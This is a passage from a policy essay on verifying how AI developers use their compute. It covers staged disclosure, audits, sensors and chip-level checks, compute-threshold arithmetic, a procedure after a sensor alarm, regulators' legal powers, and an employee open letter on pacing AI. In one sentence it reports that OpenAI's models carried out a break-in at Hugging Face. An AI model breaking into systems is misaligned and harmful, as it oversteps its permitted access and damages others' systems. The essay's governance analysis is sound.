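Inference checks could build on existing products, but mostly for companies that cooperate. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rated 20 ways to govern models in use and found that 15 build on technology that companies already sell or run. None was adequate against a highly capable state deploying the model itself. Fine-tuning also removes some safeguards inside a model, although controls on the platform around it can survive. The ratings are judgements, but a second person who rated a random subset agreed with them fairly well (0.74 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement).

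A sensible plan would be to use inference-only checks at sites that just serve customers, while testing training verification on a few declared runs. The regulator would gain experience with both and would have a method for the sites where companies build new models.

### A possible sequence

A regulator could introduce the measures in four stages, moving on only when the evidence supported it.

| Stage | What it adds | What would justify the next stage |
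|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Comparable totals, and a written claim that an auditor can test | Companies can produce complete logs |
| On-site audit | An independent count of chips, interviews, and repeats of sample jobs | Audits still leave room for a run that breaks the rules |
| External sensors | Evidence between visits that the company didn't write | Sensors work at full scale but leave important gaps |
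| Built-in checks | Signed records from each chip, and possibly a way to stop a run | – |

Audits should follow disclosure quickly, because unaudited logs are still self-reports. Companies might need a few months to make their logs consistent, and the first auditors could help them. Cloud companies could do most of the logging for small developers that rent their chips.

A regulator can calculate when audits are no longer enough. Training with 10^26 FLOP takes about 69 million GPU-hours on H100s. That is 1.9% of the roughly 3.7 billion GPU-hours that a developer with 1.7 million H100s has in three months. Auditors can therefore rule out a run of that size within a quarter if they can account for more than 98.1% of the developer's compute. If they can account for only 94%, the unexplained compute is more than enough for the run, and the regulator has a good reason to ask for sensors. A slower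 run would use less compute each quarter, so the auditors should also add up the unexplained compute over a year or more.

Sensors need a trial before they become compulsory, because the published experiments used only a few GPUs. A few developers could volunteer one cluster each, and the regulator could compare the sensors' alarms with the audited logs to see how many were false. The field is still small. *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026) describes a small group of engineers working on the technology, and *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that just over 100 people met in May 2026 to discuss sensors, recomputation and other ways to check AI systems.

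Work on built-in checks shouldn't wait for the results of the earlier stages. If chipmakers began designing them in January 2029 instead of January 2027, the estimate for when they would be in widespread use would move to between autumn 2032 and the start of 2037. Governments could pay for prototypes now and decide later whether to require the checks. If audits and sensors proved good enough for domestic companies, a government might need the new chips only for agreements with rivals, or not at all.

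### What should happen after an alarm

Existing proposals leave open much of what should follow an alarm. Suppose a sensor flags 1,000 chips at a site that is supposed to serve customers. A regulator could respond in this order:

1. **Records.** The developer supplies the log entries for those chips and hours. Most cases should end here.
2. **Recomputation.** The inspector repeats a random sample of the declared jobs to see whether the answers match.
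3. **Inspection.** If they don't match, or the developer can't produce the data, inspectors visit the site, examine the chips and cables, and interview staff.
4. **Decision and appeal.** The regulator explains its findings, and the developer can challenge them before people who took no part in the investigation.
5. **Penalty.** The developer pays a fine. For a serious or repeated violation, it loses access to some or all of its compute.

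An appeal can take months, while one of the largest sites can complete 10^26 FLOP of training in four days, so the regulator would need temporary powers to act before the final decision. At $2 per chip-hour, pausing the 1,000 suspicious chips would cost the developer about $48,000 a day, while stopping a site with 100,000 chips would cost $4.8 million a day. It would therefore be reasonable to pause a few chips as soon as the recomputation fails, but to require much stronger evidence before closing the site.

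The regulator could also order the developer not to use, copy or delete the disputed weights until the case is over. This would let an innocent developer carry on with its other work without letting a guilty one gain by dragging out the appeal.

The European Commission can already carry out part of this procedure, since it can evaluate models, fine developers and restrict sales, but it would probably need a new law to install sensors in data centres. California and New York rely mainly on fines. None of the three laws lets a regulator switch off a developer's chips. A cloud company can cut off a customer under its contract, and the US government can refuse to export more chips to a foreign buyer, but neither can easily restrict an American company that owns its data centres. Amodei's proposed power to block dangerous training would fill part of this gap.

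Someone also has to investigate. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the state's legislature passed SB 813, a bill to certify independent AI verifiers by 2028. It also reports that METR's inquiry into the break-in at Hugging Face used $400,000 worth of AI tokens, and that OpenAI, whose models had carried out the break-in, paid for them. This doesn't show that the inquiry was biased, but funding inquiries through a fee on all large developers would avoid the conflict of interest.

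### What AI companies' employees have asked for

In July 2026, employees of leading AI companies asked the US government, in the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The letter had 1,134 signatures when it came out (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and now has 1,171, including those of Amodei, Kaplan and Pachocki.

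The letter says that the world may need the option to buy time and that nobody yet has the tools to do so. Its request is narrower than some reports suggested, such as ABC7 Los Angeles' *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), which said that the signatories had urged the government to slow AI down. Some signatories do want a slowdown now and say so in their personal comments.

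The letter also doesn't call for minimum safety standards. It doesn't mention compulsory tests, security levels or a compute threshold, so someone could sign it while opposing all of them. It is better evidence of support for research on verification, which minimum standards would also need.

Supporters of "pacing" disagree about what to do with such tools. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then negotiate a slowdown with China. Both would need evidence of what companies do with their chips, and companies could begin to supply it without a new law. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote beside his signature that he would like developers to start designing these mechanisms voluntarily, before the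 government gets involved.
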